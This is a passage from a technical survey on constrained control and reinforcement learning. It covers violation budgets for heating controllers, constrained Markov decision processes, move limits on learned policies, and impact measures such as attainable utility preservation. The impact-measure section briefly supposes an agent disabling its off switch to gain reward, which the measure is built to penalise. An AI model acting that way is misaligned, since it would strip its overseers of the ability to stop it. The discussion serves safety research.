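The budget's main advantage is that users can choose the amount of violation in advance. The ordinary MPC also reached about 0.02 Kh per step with one of its penalty weights, but the researchers had to find that weight by trial and error, and the controller accumulated a large violation early in the test. The next table gives the average violation with the budget controller under four combinations of sensor noise and forecast error.

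| Sensor noise (K) | Forecast error | Violation with a budget of 0.020 (Kh per step) | Violation with a budget of 0.050 (Kh per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | low | 0.0198 | 0.0496 |
| 0.3 | low | 0.0200 | 0.0496 |
| 0.1 | high | 0.0197 | 0.0489 |
| 0.3 | high | 0.0194 | 0.0430 |

In the worst setting, the controller responded only partly to the larger budget, and the results varied much more between runs. Shi and Jones attribute this to the 1 K cap. Once the bounds have loosened by 1 K, more unused budget cannot loosen them further. The controller therefore violated the bounds less than the budget allowed and used slightly more energy than it needed to.

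A second simulation gave each room of a two-room apartment its own violation budget, although both rooms shared a heat pump. With budgets of 0.02 and 0.05 Kh per step, the rooms' violations ended at 0.0194 and 0.0491. Swapping the budgets swapped the results. Separate budgets prevent the controller from making up for one cold room by keeping the other warm.

The field test took place in an occupied Swiss house with underfloor heating, in three runs of six days each. Following feedback from the residents, the researchers counted only violations of the lower bound, which ranged from 19.5 to 21.5 °C depending on sunshine. Budgets of 0.015 and 0.030 Kh per step produced violations of 0.0145 and 0.0278. With a budget of 0.050, the violation was only 0.0284, because the weather was so mild that the room stayed fairly warm with almost no heating in the last three days. Because the weather differed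 between runs, the test does not show how much energy the controller saves.

The third run ended with about 12.4 Kh unspent. If cold weather had followed, the controller could have planned for the maximum violation, 0.5 K in this test, for about a day and a half before the account restored the bounds. The token buckets described earlier avoid this buildup because a full bucket gains no more tokens. A designer could cap the account in the same way.

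### Budgeting how often instead of how much

The preceding method, by Shi and colleagues, limited the violation rate, so its controller responds the same way to shallow and deep violations. With a 5% target, this allowed the school and the office to have about 20 to 30 times as many kelvin-hours of violation as the house at nearly the same rate.

The older controller also cannot widen the band beyond its original limits, because it can only reduce its margin to zero. When Shi and Jones gave it a target of 60%, the room was outside the band in 39.5% of steps.

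However, the older method has a mathematical guarantee. Its backup, the building's default controller, takes over when the room has been outside its band too often or when the temperature leaves a much wider range, such as 15 to 30 °C. Shi and colleagues proved that the long-run violation rate stays at or below the target if the backup keeps its own violation rate at or below that target whenever it runs for long enough. The proof does not depend on the accuracy of the model or the distribution of the errors.

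The guarantee is weak over short periods. If the backup needs N steps to bring its violation rate down, a controller with a 5% target and an account that starts at zero can exceed its allowance by up to 0.95 × (N + 1) violations. For a backup that needs a day, or 96 steps, that is 92 extra violations, which would add 6.9 percentage points to the violation rate over two weeks but only 0.3 over a year. In the simulations, the controller did much better than this worst case.

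Shi and Jones dropped the requirement for a backup, which makes their controller easier to set up. They support it with tests but offer no comparable guarantee.

### Twelve weights on the same house

A user who can adjust only a penalty weight cannot easily predict the total violation. Liebeskind and colleagues showed this in the Brussels house by applying twelve weights between 0.02 and 2 to an MPC controller and to two reinforcement learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). They also tested a hard-constrained version of each. The table gives averages over three two-week tests.

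| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (Kh) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC, hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, hard | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, hard | 2.76 | 12.7 |

The weight had most of its effect between about 0.05 and 0.4. The MPC controller did not heat at all with a weight of 0.07, but it did at 0.11. The same weight could also give quite different results in different algorithms, particularly when it was small, so a weight tuned for one controller is a poor guide to what another will do.

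Avoiding each kelvin-hour of violation took much more energy as the total approached zero. At weights between 0.05 and 0.4, it took between 0.0004 and 0.003 kWh per square meter, or at most 0.6 kWh for the 192 m² house. Going from a weight of 2 to the hard constraint took 13 kWh per kelvin-hour avoided with MPC, 25 with SAC and 75 with DDPG. The practical reason to allow a budget is that avoiding the last few kelvin-hours takes the most energy, and people may hardly notice them if the temperature is only slightly outside the limits.

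All three hard versions still violated the bounds, because a test could start outside them and the house had no cooling. The hard MPC was in effect a soft one with a weight of 1,000.

These figures are optimistic for a real house because the forecasts were exact. Liebeskind and colleagues caution that forecast errors may affect the hard and soft versions differently.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

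The hard versions of the two learning algorithms rely on a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a problem by its states, the available actions, the probability of each next state and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a budget d. The learner looks for the policy that solves

maximize E[r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …]

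subject to E[c(0) + γ·c(1) + γ²·c(2) + …] ≤ d

where r is the reward, c is the cost and E is the average over everything that could happen. In a building, r is usually minus the energy use and c is the violation in kelvins. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count less. Liebeskind and colleagues used 0.99 for the cost, which means that a violation 24 hours ahead counts only 38% as much as one now.

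The constraint applies to an expected sum, not to each step or each run. Shi and Jones instead track the violation that has actually occurred.

The Lagrangian method from the first section solves this problem by giving the budget a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and maximizing

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

Training raises this penalty weight while the expected cost is above d and lowers it while the cost is below d.

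That adjustment failed in the Brussels house because Liebeskind and colleagues set d to zero. Some runs began outside the band, so the expected violation was always positive and λ could only rise. It reached its ceiling of 100 in all ten training runs, so that ceiling, which the designers had chosen, determined how the controllers traded energy against comfort. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that a positive d would let λ settle, but would also replace the requirement at every step with a limit on total violation.

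In *Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies*, Sanchez and Cai (2025) set a small positive budget and got better results. Their study, from Purdue University and the University of Oklahoma, simulated cooling a 100 m² office for a month, with electricity almost three times as expensive from noon to 6 p.m. The temperature band was 21.5 to 23.5 °C when the office was occupied and 1 K wider on each side otherwise.

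They used constrained policy optimization, which has no penalty weight for the designer to choose. At each training update, it searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that stay close to the current policy and keep the expected violation within d. For comparison, they trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an unconstrained method, using several penalty weights.

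| Controller | Cost for the month | Violation (Kh) |
|---|---|---|
| MPC that minimizes energy | $29.7 | 0 |
| MPC that minimizes cost | $23.0 | 0 |
| PPO, penalty weight 0.1 | $22.0 | 30.4 |
| PPO, penalty weight 1 | $27.0 | 1.4 |
| PPO, penalty weight 10 | $27.2 | 0.1 |
| Constrained, neural network | $26.0 | 1.1 |
| Constrained, linear policy | $24.9 | 0.3 |

The constrained linear policy cost 16.1% less than the energy-minimizing MPC, and its violation was only 1.3 °C-steps, or about 0.3 Kh. It saved money by cooling the office before the expensive hours, but it used 30% more energy. The cost-minimizing MPC saved more, 22.5%, but its model was identical to the simulated building, an advantage a real controller would not have.

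Sanchez and Cai also varied d from 0 to 5. As d approached zero, training became unstable, because the updates were aimed only at reducing violation and no longer improved the cost. A budget of 0.1 was enough to avoid this. The method still needed more than ten months of simulated data to learn a reasonable policy, so it would be hard to train from scratch in an occupied building.

### Severe events within a budget

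A violation budget can permit harm as long as the average is acceptable. For a house, a budget of 0.005 Kh per step adds up to 175 Kh over a year. An empty house with a lower bound of 16 °C uses 16 Kh for each hour at 0 °C, so the year's budget would cover almost 11 hours at that temperature, enough to risk burst pipes. The budget alone would allow this, but in Shi and Jones's design, the 1 K cap on loosening the bounds keeps the controller from planning anything like it.

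A shorter accounting period reduces the largest event that a budget allows. At the same rate, a one-day budget is 0.48 Kh, or half an hour at about 1 K outside the band. A one-step budget allows just 0.02 K and is practically a state limit. But short periods remove much of the flexibility that makes a budget useful, since one surprise arrival would exceed the daily budget many times over.

Budgets on expected cost also give little weight to unlikely disasters. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 of 100 runs and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, although one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

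They looked for this problem in five standard algorithms on simulated robot navigation tasks, where the robot incurs a cost for each safety violation. The average cost of the worst tenth of runs was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Many of the policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the failures were not limited to rare runs. Constrained policy optimization, the method from the Purdue study, showed the problem most clearly. On one task its average cost was 19, within the budget of 25, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. It had also largely stopped doing the task, earning about a ninth as much reward as the best algorithms.

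A policy can also meet an average limit while failing every time in the same situation. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) describes a planner that never violates its constraint in easy scenarios but often violates it in a hard one. If hard scenarios make up 5% of the total, a 5% budget lets the policy fail in all of them. The paper's remedy is to apply the limit to each scenario separately, much as Shi and Jones gave each room its own budget.

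Researchers have proposed several stricter forms of the constraint. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits the average cost at each step, so low costs at one step cannot offset high costs at another. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) uses a measure that ignores unused allowance from other training episodes, so a learner cannot make up for a very unsafe start with later caution.

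*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) goes further and limits the expected future cost after every sequence of events that can occur. An ordinary budget can allow a 10% chance of entering a state where heavy costs are certain. The stricter rule allows this only if the expected cost from that state onward is also within its limit. But all of these constraints limit averages, so a policy can satisfy them while risking a severe event, if that event is unlikely enough.

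Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of methods for directly controlling the worst runs. One gave the policy its remaining budget as an input and replaced the reward with a penalty once the policy had exceeded the budget. In navigation among dense hazards, none of the methods brought the worst tenth of runs within budget, even when the reward fell almost to zero.

The same researchers had more success with simulated robots that run or hop. Each step in which the robot exceeded a speed threshold counted as one violation, with a budget of 25 violations in a run of up to 1,000 steps. This is a violation budget for a rate limit, since speed is the rate of change of position. On the two tasks where the worst runs had accumulated the most violations, several methods brought those runs within budget without losing much reward. One was a standard Lagrangian method trained with a lower budget.

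Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference lies in how often a policy can be both safe and successful in the same run. A runner can usually slow down and keep going, but a navigator may have a hazard directly in its path. This is encouraging for rate limits, but the cost counts only how many steps exceed the threshold, so it treats slight and extreme speeding as equal, just as a violation rate treats 20.5 °C and 16 °C as equal.

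Building rules sometimes combine a count, a measure of severity and a ceiling. IES's *Adaptive Comfort Criteria*, a help page for building simulation software, lists three British and European tests for overheating. The temperature may exceed the comfort threshold by 1 K or more for at most 3% of occupied hours from May to September. A daily total of hours weighted by degrees above the threshold may not exceed 6, and the temperature may never exceed the threshold by more than 4 K. A room counts as overheated only if it fails two of the tests. If a room's only time above the threshold is a single hour at 5 K, it fails the third test but passes the other two, so it does not count as overheated. The UK government's *Research into overheating in new homes phase 1* used a standard for new homes that has two criteria, one of which is the 3% rule, and a home must meet both.

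For irreversible effects, the ceiling should rule out an action even when the budget would allow it. A budget lets an agent offset more violation now with less later. That is reasonable for a slightly cool evening, but a month of perfect temperatures does not repair a burst pipe. Similarly, if breaking the vase in the earlier example from Amodei and colleagues counts as one unit of violation and the agent is allowed an expected 0.1 units a day, it can break a vase every ten days and stay within its budget.

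A zero budget in training is not a good substitute for a hard limit, given the behavior of the multipliers in the Brussels house and the unstable training at Purdue. Enforcing the limit outside the learned objective is more promising. The air mission planner does this for a constraint it can check in advance, by removing plans whose strike route breaks it before the policy chooses. Other violations depend on how the mission unfolds, so the planner learns to avoid them from their costs. The wide temperature range of Shi and colleagues is a similar safeguard, since the backup takes over whenever the room leaves that range, however much budget remains.

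In a house, the equivalent is a frost thermostat that overrides the controller and turns on the heating at, say, 8 °C. The threshold has to be well above freezing because a cold house takes time to warm up and pipes near an outside wall may be colder than the sensor.

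## Building rate limits into learned policies

Clipping each change in a learned policy's output enforces a move limit, but the policy may perform badly if its training doesn't account for the clipping. In *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, Liao, Yu and Yang (2026) limited how far each joint command of a simulated robot could move per step. On one running robot, a learner with the limit built into its policy had an average return (the total reward in a run) of 4,290, compared with 1,798 for a learner trained without accounting for the clipping under the same limit.

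### Why learned policies make abrupt moves

A tiny change in a neural network's inputs can cause a large change in its output. In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, Kwak and Hwang (2026) identify this sensitivity as the reason learned controllers oscillate, which wears out machinery and can be dangerous. Training also does not discourage movement unless the reward penalizes it.

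*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (Li and van Kampen, 2025) describes an extreme case in simulated networks that learn in flight to control an aircraft's angle of attack, the angle between its nose and the oncoming air. Without smoothing, the networks commanded close to the maximum whenever the tracking error exceeded about 0.1°. Their commands therefore jumped from one extreme to the other as the error hovered around zero, much as the cheapest heating plan of Cigler and colleagues jumped between full power and none. The networks also had trouble unlearning this behavior, because an output function near its maximum passes almost no training signal back to the weights.

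### The previous action as an input

Suppose a heater's setting runs from 0 to 1 and can change by at most 0.3 per step. Two rooms have the same temperature and forecast, but the first room's heater is off and the second's is at full power. The next setting must be between 0 and 0.3 in the first room and between 0.7 and 1 in the second. These ranges don't overlap, so a policy whose only inputs are temperatures and forecasts cannot satisfy the limit in both rooms.

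Clipping its output would keep the heater within the limit but would make learning harder. A request for 0.5 would produce 0.3 in one room and 0.7 in the other, and nothing the learner observes would explain the difference. Liao and colleagues proved that adding the previous action to the observed state solves this problem. Burns and colleagues used the same state augmentation in their air conditioner.

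The stored action has to be the one the equipment carried out. Mulayim and colleagues found that in a real house, a communication fault can keep a new setpoint from reaching the thermostat while the log records it as sent. They recommend reading the setpoint back before learning from the data. A controller with a move limit would need the same check, since otherwise it would measure the next change from the wrong starting point.

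### Penalties on changes in action

The simplest approach adds a charge for movement to the training loss. Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), a method from 2021, adds two charges:

task loss + λ_T · |π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})| + λ_S · |π(s_t) − π(s̃_t)|

Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and s̃_t is a randomly perturbed copy of the current state. The λ_T term discourages large changes in action from one step to the next, while the λ_S term encourages similar actions in similar states. Kwak and Hwang object that many of the perturbed states would never occur in practice, so CAPS can smooth the policy in the wrong places.

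Their own method, ASAP, treats two states as similar if they could both have followed from the same previous state. It trains a second output, p, to predict the next action one step ahead, and penalizes the policy for departing from the prediction:

‖π(s_t) − p(s_{t−1})‖²

To this it adds a penalty on curvature, which comes from an earlier method:

‖c / (tanh(d) + ε)‖²

The numerator c is the curvature that Cigler and colleagues penalized in their heating controller, and d is the change from the first to the last of the three actions used to compute c. The denominator makes the penalty less sensitive to the scale of the actions, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

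The table gives results for a one-legged and a two-legged simulated robot, each trained with two standard algorithms. The oscillation score averages the frequencies in the action signal, weighted by their strength, so a lower score means smoother actions.

| Robot and algorithm | Oscillation: no penalty | CAPS | ASAP | Return: no penalty | CAPS | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leg, PPO | 1.71 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 2,902 | 2,362 | 2,691 |
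| Two legs, PPO | 1.76 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 2,654 | 2,179 | 3,128 |
| One leg, SAC | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 3,349 | 3,413 | 3,448 |
| Two legs, SAC | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 4,476 | 4,320 | 4,665 |

ASAP was smoother than CAPS in all four cases. The returns are harder to compare because their standard deviations with PPO were around 1,000. CAPS did little for the policies trained with SAC, so a penalty that works with one algorithm may not work with another.

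Neither method slows the policy down once it is running, because the penalties apply only in training, but they can interfere with training itself. When a simulated arm learned to lift a cube, ASAP cut oscillation by 60% and left the average return about the same, but the spread in returns between runs doubled. Kwak and Hwang think the penalty limited exploration, so some runs never learned the task properly.

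These penalties do not guarantee a limit on the size of a move, so a smooth policy can still be a fast one. ASAP's curvature penalty does not discourage a steady, fast ramp. For the actions 0, 0.5 and 1, the numerator is 1 − 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 0, although each move is 0.5 and would break a limit of 0.3. If the ramp is predictable, the other penalty is also zero.

A smoothness penalty can also fail when combined with other safety measures. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with a method that gives each constraint violation some probability of ending the run. In effect, this multiplies the reward, including any penalties, by the probability that the run continues. If a jerky move carries a 1-point penalty and a violation has an 80% chance of ending the run,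 the penalty is reduced to 0.2 points. The policy is therefore penalized less for jerky movement when the robot is violating a constraint. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this by giving a bounded reward for smooth movement instead of penalizing jerks.

### A constraint with an adaptive weight

A fixed penalty weight has no direct connection to a limit in degrees per second. Li and van Kampen instead chose a threshold and let the weight adjust itself. Their constraint is

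g(k) = ⅛ · |u(k) − û(k+1)|⁴ ≤ ε

where u(k) is the current command and û(k+1) is the command the network would give in the predicted next state. They set ε to 1.25 × 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to a change of 0.01° per step. The actuator itself could move the control surface by 0.6° per step. After each step, the weight λ changes by

λ(k+1) = max(0, λ(k) + η · (g(k) − ε))

This is the Lagrangian method of the previous section, applied to movement and updated during flight.

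One network turned the error in the angle of attack into a desired pitch rate (how fast the nose should rise or fall), and a second moved the control surface to achieve it. Li and van Kampen tried three update rates η for the second network's weight. They then froze the trained networks and tested them in seven scenarios with aerodynamic properties off by up to 30%.

| Update rate η | Average change in surface command per step in training | Average tracking error in the tests |
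|---|---|---|
| 0.00440 | 0.598° | 0.147° |
| 0.00448 | 0.0022° | 0.277° |
| 0.00450 | 0.0024° | 0.047° |
| 0.00440, with a low-pass filter | 0.0024° | 0.077° |

Without any smoothing, the average change was 0.281°. The lowest update rate thus made the surface command jerkier than it was without smoothing, while raising that rate by less than 2% made the command about 270 times smoother. The method requires choosing an update rate instead of a weight, and that choice can be just as delicate. Li and van Kampen acknowledge this sensitivity.

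The controller with the middle update rate had by far the largest error. The weight of its penalty on movement kept growing because brief peaks in the command still exceeded the threshold. The growing penalty made the network too sluggish to follow fast maneuvers. The resulting errors led to new abrupt commands, so the excessive penalty caused some of the movement it was meant to prevent.

The method treats the threshold as a target and doesn't strictly enforce it. But once training had settled, the measured changes in surface position stayed below 0.007° per step with the two higher update rates and with the filter. The filter smooths the desired pitch rate before it reaches the second network. It is a simple alternative to a larger weight, but it delays the signal and introduced some oscillation of its own.

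### An output layer that cannot exceed the limit

Liao and colleagues build the limit into the last layer of the network. The network produces an unrestricted number u, and the layer turns it into an action:

a = a_prev + R · u / √(1 + u²)

The fraction is always between −1 and 1, so the action can never move by more than R. The value of R depends on the direction:

upward (u > 0): R = the smaller of δ and a_max − a_prev

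downward (u < 0): R = the smaller of δ and a_prev − a_min

where δ is the move limit and a_min and a_max are the ends of the action's range.

Suppose an action can range from −1 to 1 and change by at most 0.3 per step. If the previous action was 0.9, the next one can be at most 0.1 higher, because the maximum is 1, but it can be up to 0.3 lower.

| Network output u | Action |
|---|---|
| −10 | 0.601 |
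| −1 | 0.688 |
| 0 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.971 |
| 10 | 0.9995 |

If the policy chooses 0.688, the next step has room to move 0.3 in either direction. The limit holds for any value of u, including the outputs of a network that is untrained or has learned bad behavior. The policy can also come arbitrarily close to every action the limit allows.

Clipping allows the same actions as the squashing layer, but every request beyond the limit gives the same result, so the learner gets no indication of which way to adjust. In the squashing layer, a larger u always moves the action further, although the effect becomes very small for large u. To keep u moderate, Liao and colleagues add a small penalty on its square. The penalty's weight is the one new setting to tune.

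A robot's joints usually have different limits. Some earlier methods keep the combined change of all joints within a sphere, whose radius cannot exceed the strictest limit. If two joints may move by up to 0.2 and 0.5, the allowed changes form a rectangle, and a circle of radius 0.2 covers only 31% of it. The share shrinks quickly as joints are added. The squashing layer limits each joint separately, so it covers the whole rectangle.

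Liao and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated robots. These are the average returns with the SAC algorithm and tight limits:

| Robot | Clipping, learner unaware | Clipping, learner aware | Squashing layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,517 | 1,998 | 3,112 |
| Humanoid | 5,191 | 5,204 | 5,620 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,798 | 3,796 | 4,290 |
| Hopper | 1,278 | 2,319 | 2,610 |

The squashing layer did best in all four cases, and again with another learning algorithm. Some of its leads are uncertain because each entry has only five training runs. On HalfCheetah, for example, its returns had a standard deviation of 682. Much of the benefit there came just from giving the learner information about the clipping. Tightening the limits reduced HalfCheetah's return by about 40%, because running fast takes large joint movements.

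### Projection inside or outside the policy

Projection works with more general limits than a range for each joint. It replaces a proposed action u with the closest allowed one:

Φ(x, u) = the ũ that minimizes ½‖ũ − u‖², subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0

where x is the current state and s describes the limits. For a single heater with only a move limit, this is the same as clipping. If the last setting was 0.9 and the limit is 0.3, a proposal of 0.2 becomes 0.6.

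A proposal of 0.4 or 0 also becomes 0.6. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. All these proposals earn the same reward, so the learner cannot tell that 0.4 was nearly acceptable and 0 was far off.

The effect depends on where the designer puts the projection. If it is outside the policy, it counts as part of the environment. The learning algorithm stays unchanged, but the critic, a network that estimates how much reward an action will lead to, has to learn from experience that many proposed actions have the same result. If the projection is inside the policy, it becomes the last layer, and the training signal passes back through it. That signal vanishes in the direction the projection moved the action. This option also requires solving an optimization problem at each step and calculating how its solution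 responds to small changes in the proposed action.

Under mild assumptions, Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable performance is the same whether the projection is inside or outside the policy. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the projection was inside. When it is outside, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to how far the projection moved the action. With a similar penalty in the policy's training loss, projecting inside the policy matched or beat projecting outside with the reward penalty in a range of tasks. For a plain move limit, where the allowed actions form a simple range, the squashing layer seems easier because it needs no solver.

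### From limited actions to limited outcomes

The squashing layer and an exact projection guarantee that each command stays within its move limit, but whether this improves the outcome depends on how the equipment and its surroundings respond. Liao and colleagues also trained a simulated Unitree H1, a humanoid robot, to walk on rough ground. It never exceeded a joint limit, but it fell in 48.7% of runs with the squashing layer and 70.2% with clipping that the learner knew about. They attribute the falls to the difficult terrain, and a second humanoid on flat ground fell in only 0.3% of runs. There is no comparison with an H1 that lacked these limits, so it is unclear how many falls they caused.

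Projection could in principle limit the rate of an outcome, if the designer has a model of how the action affects that outcome. For example, the West Lafayette house loses 6.5 kW of heat at 21 °C and has a capacitance of 7.08 kWh per degree. To keep it from cooling faster than 0.5 K per hour, the heating must supply at least 6.5 − 0.5 × 7.08, or about 3 kW, so projection would raise a proposal of zero to 3 kW. But if an open window adds 4 kW of heat loss, the house cools by almost 1.1 K per hour, more than twice the limit, even though the projected action was correct according to the model.

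Few studies seem to train a policy to limit an outcome's rate of change. Tetteh and Fleming limited only the number of time steps their running robots spent above a speed threshold, not the speed itself. Li and van Kampen also came close. Their first network outputs a target pitch rate, which is the rate of change of an outcome, capped at 20° per second. The aircraft's actual pitch rate depends on how well the second network tracks that target.

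Similarly, a policy that may raise a thermostat's setpoint by only 1 K per hour will usually warm the house at about that rate, as long as the thermostat tracks the setpoint well. Fournier and colleagues used ramped setpoints in this way, but without a learned policy.

### A learned controller in an occupied house

Mulayim and colleagues tested a learning controller for a month in the same Indiana house, and with the same thermostat, as their MPC controller. It learned its starting behavior from records of how the existing controls had run the house, then adjusted itself every night.

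| | Constant setpoint | MPC | Learning controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, corrected for weather | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, also corrected for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of dissatisfied people | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The learning controller's lead in energy savings was well within the uncertainty. The 95% interval for its 20.9% saving runs from 2.6 to 38.4%. More than half of that saving came from keeping the house cooler. After correction for indoor temperature, MPC saved more, but that difference was not statistically significant either. The controllers also ran in different winters, with 23 usable days of data for each.

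The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learning controller. The first report came on the second day, when the house had become quite cold, and the controller quickly gave more weight to comfort. The other two came when both the setpoint and the house were at 18 °C. This suggests that the temperature itself was the problem, so a rate limit would probably not have prevented those two reports.

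Neither controller had a limit on how fast the setpoint could change, although a fixed rule prohibited setpoints below 17 °C. Mulayim and colleagues suggested a penalty on fast changes as future work, mainly to protect the equipment. Even without that penalty, the learning controller split its morning warm-up into two stages on one mild day, starting with a rise from 18 to 19.5 °C at 6 a.m. This kept demand within the heat pump's capacity and avoided using the less efficient backup heater. A policy may learn to avoid abrupt changes that lower its reward, even without an explicit limit, but a designer who needs the limit to hold every time cannot rely on this.

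### Slower recovery and oscillation

In August 1993, a Swedish JAS 39 Gripen fighter crashed during an air display over Stockholm. The pilot's large, rapid stick movements had driven the control surfaces to their maximum speed, a condition engineers call rate saturation. The surfaces fell behind the commands, the aircraft responded late, and the pilot lost control and ejected. Saab later added software to reduce the delay that rate saturation causes.

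A simple calculation shows where the delay comes from. Suppose a pilot or controller asks a surface to swing 20° to either side once per second. This requires a peak speed of 126° per second. If the surface can move at only 40° per second, it swings by just 10° and turns around a sixth of a second late, which is a lag of 60° in a cycle of 360°. For a surface that always moves at its limit r, the lag is

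arccos(π·r / (2·A·ω))

where A is the requested swing and ω is 2π times the number of cycles per second. Asking for 40° instead of 20° does not make the surface swing any further, but it increases the lag to 76°. A pilot or a policy that reacts to a weak response by pushing harder therefore makes the timing worse.

The same thing can happen in the West Lafayette house, with 7 °C outside and a hypothetical 20 kW heater whose output can change by at most 8 kW per hour. A crude controller raises the output whenever the house is below 21 °C and lowers it whenever the house is above 21 °C. If the house warms up at full power, then when it reaches 21 °C the heater is still supplying 13.5 kW more than the house loses. The output takes over an hour and a half to fall to the rate of heat loss, and the house overshoots by about 1.5 K. The temperature then swings by roughly 0.4 K on either side of 21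 °C, in cycles of about three hours that fade slowly. Without the move limit, this controller would switch the heater on and off and keep the house close to 21 °C.

A planner would avoid most of the overshoot by reducing the heat early. A learned policy can learn to do the same if it trains with the limit and receives its previous action as an input. Adding the limit after training is riskier, because the policy learned to control a system that responded immediately.

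Other systems can fail completely if the correction builds up too slowly. Consider an unstable system such as a robot losing its balance, with displacement x and a correction u between −1 and 1:

dx/dt = x + u

When the correction starts at zero and can change by at most m per second, the system recovers only if the initial displacement is smaller than m·(1 − e^(−1/m)).

| Move limit (per second) | Largest recoverable displacement |
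|---|---|
| none | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 |

A limit of 0.3 per second leaves less than a third of the original range. A tight limit may look safe in ordinary operation, when the system is near balance, and cause problems only after a large disturbance.

### Asymmetric limits and exempt actions

Often only one direction of change needs a strict limit. Liao and colleagues used the same limit for increases and decreases, but their output layer already calculates the two separately, so a designer could replace δ with a limit of 0.3 for increases and 1 for decreases. An action of 0.9 could then still rise by only 0.1, to 1, but could fall by 1, to −0.1, in one step. Their proof should still hold, since it treats each direction separately.

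Limiting how fast the crude heating controller can increase the heating, but not how fast it can reduce it, would remove the 1.5 K overshoot. The house would still dip about 0.4 K below 21 °C in each cycle because the heating would increase slowly. In a house at risk of freezing, the heating needs to be able to increase quickly. A fixed asymmetric limit therefore works only if emergencies always call for a change in the same direction.

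Otherwise the designer can exempt a particular action from the limit, such as switching the heater off if it overheats. The action has to be safe from any state in which the system might use it. Switching off a heater is usually safe, but cutting power to a walking robot's motors makes the robot fall.

Exempting an action from the rate limit can make a projection ambiguous. If the heater's last setting was 0.9 and the limit is 0.3, the allowed settings are 0.6 to 1, plus 0 if switching off is exempt. A proposal of 0.3 is equally close to 0 and 0.6, so there is no single closest allowed setting. For this reason, Markgraf and colleagues assume a set of safe actions without such gaps. It is simpler to project onto 0.6 to 1 and let a separate rule switch the heater off.

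That rule should depend on a measurement, such as the heater's own temperature, not on a request from the policy. If the policy could choose the exempt action at any time, it could switch the heater off whenever that saved energy, and the room would cool as fast as if there were no limit on decreases. After the rule acts, the software must also record 0 as the previous action. With a limit of 0.3, the heater then needs three steps to return to 0.9.

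## Measuring change when side effects cannot be listed in advance

The designer of a rate limit has to choose which variable to limit, such as a room temperature or a heater setting. But a general agent can change things that nobody thought to measure. A robot that tidies a kitchen might break a vase, lock a cupboard or let the cat out, and a designer who writes a limit for each of these will miss others.

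Impact measures are attempts to define change in general, without such a list. In their 2018 work, Krakovna and colleagues split the problem into two choices: a baseline state to compare the world with, and a measure of how far the world deviates from it. At each step the agent then receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where r is the task reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation and β is a weight. A suitable weight makes the penalty large enough to protect the vase from the earlier example but small enough to allow the omelette.

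### Measuring change by what is still possible

The simplest deviation measure counts how many things differ from the baseline. But it treats a box in the middle of the room the same as a box wedged in a corner, where nobody can get it out. Relative reachability instead compares which states the agent can still reach. Let

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps from state x to state y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. R is 1 for the current state, smaller for states that take longer to reach, and 0 for states that are out of reach. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states y in the set S:

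d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses goals in place of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, defined the penalty as

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing and Q_i(s, a) is how much reward the agent could get for an auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent maximizes

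R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is now the task reward, λ is a weight and Scale(s) is the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅). The auxiliary goals can be random, because breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase. Gains count as well as losses, for a reason to do with shutdown. An agent that disables its off switch can achieve more than one that is off, so a measure that counted only losses would not discourage it.

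For example, suppose a robot stands to the left or right of a vase. In one step, it can switch sides or knock the vase over. The table gives the reachability of the four states, with γ = 0.9, for a robot that starts on the left.

| State to reach | After staying put | After moving right | After breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, vase intact | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right, vase intact | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
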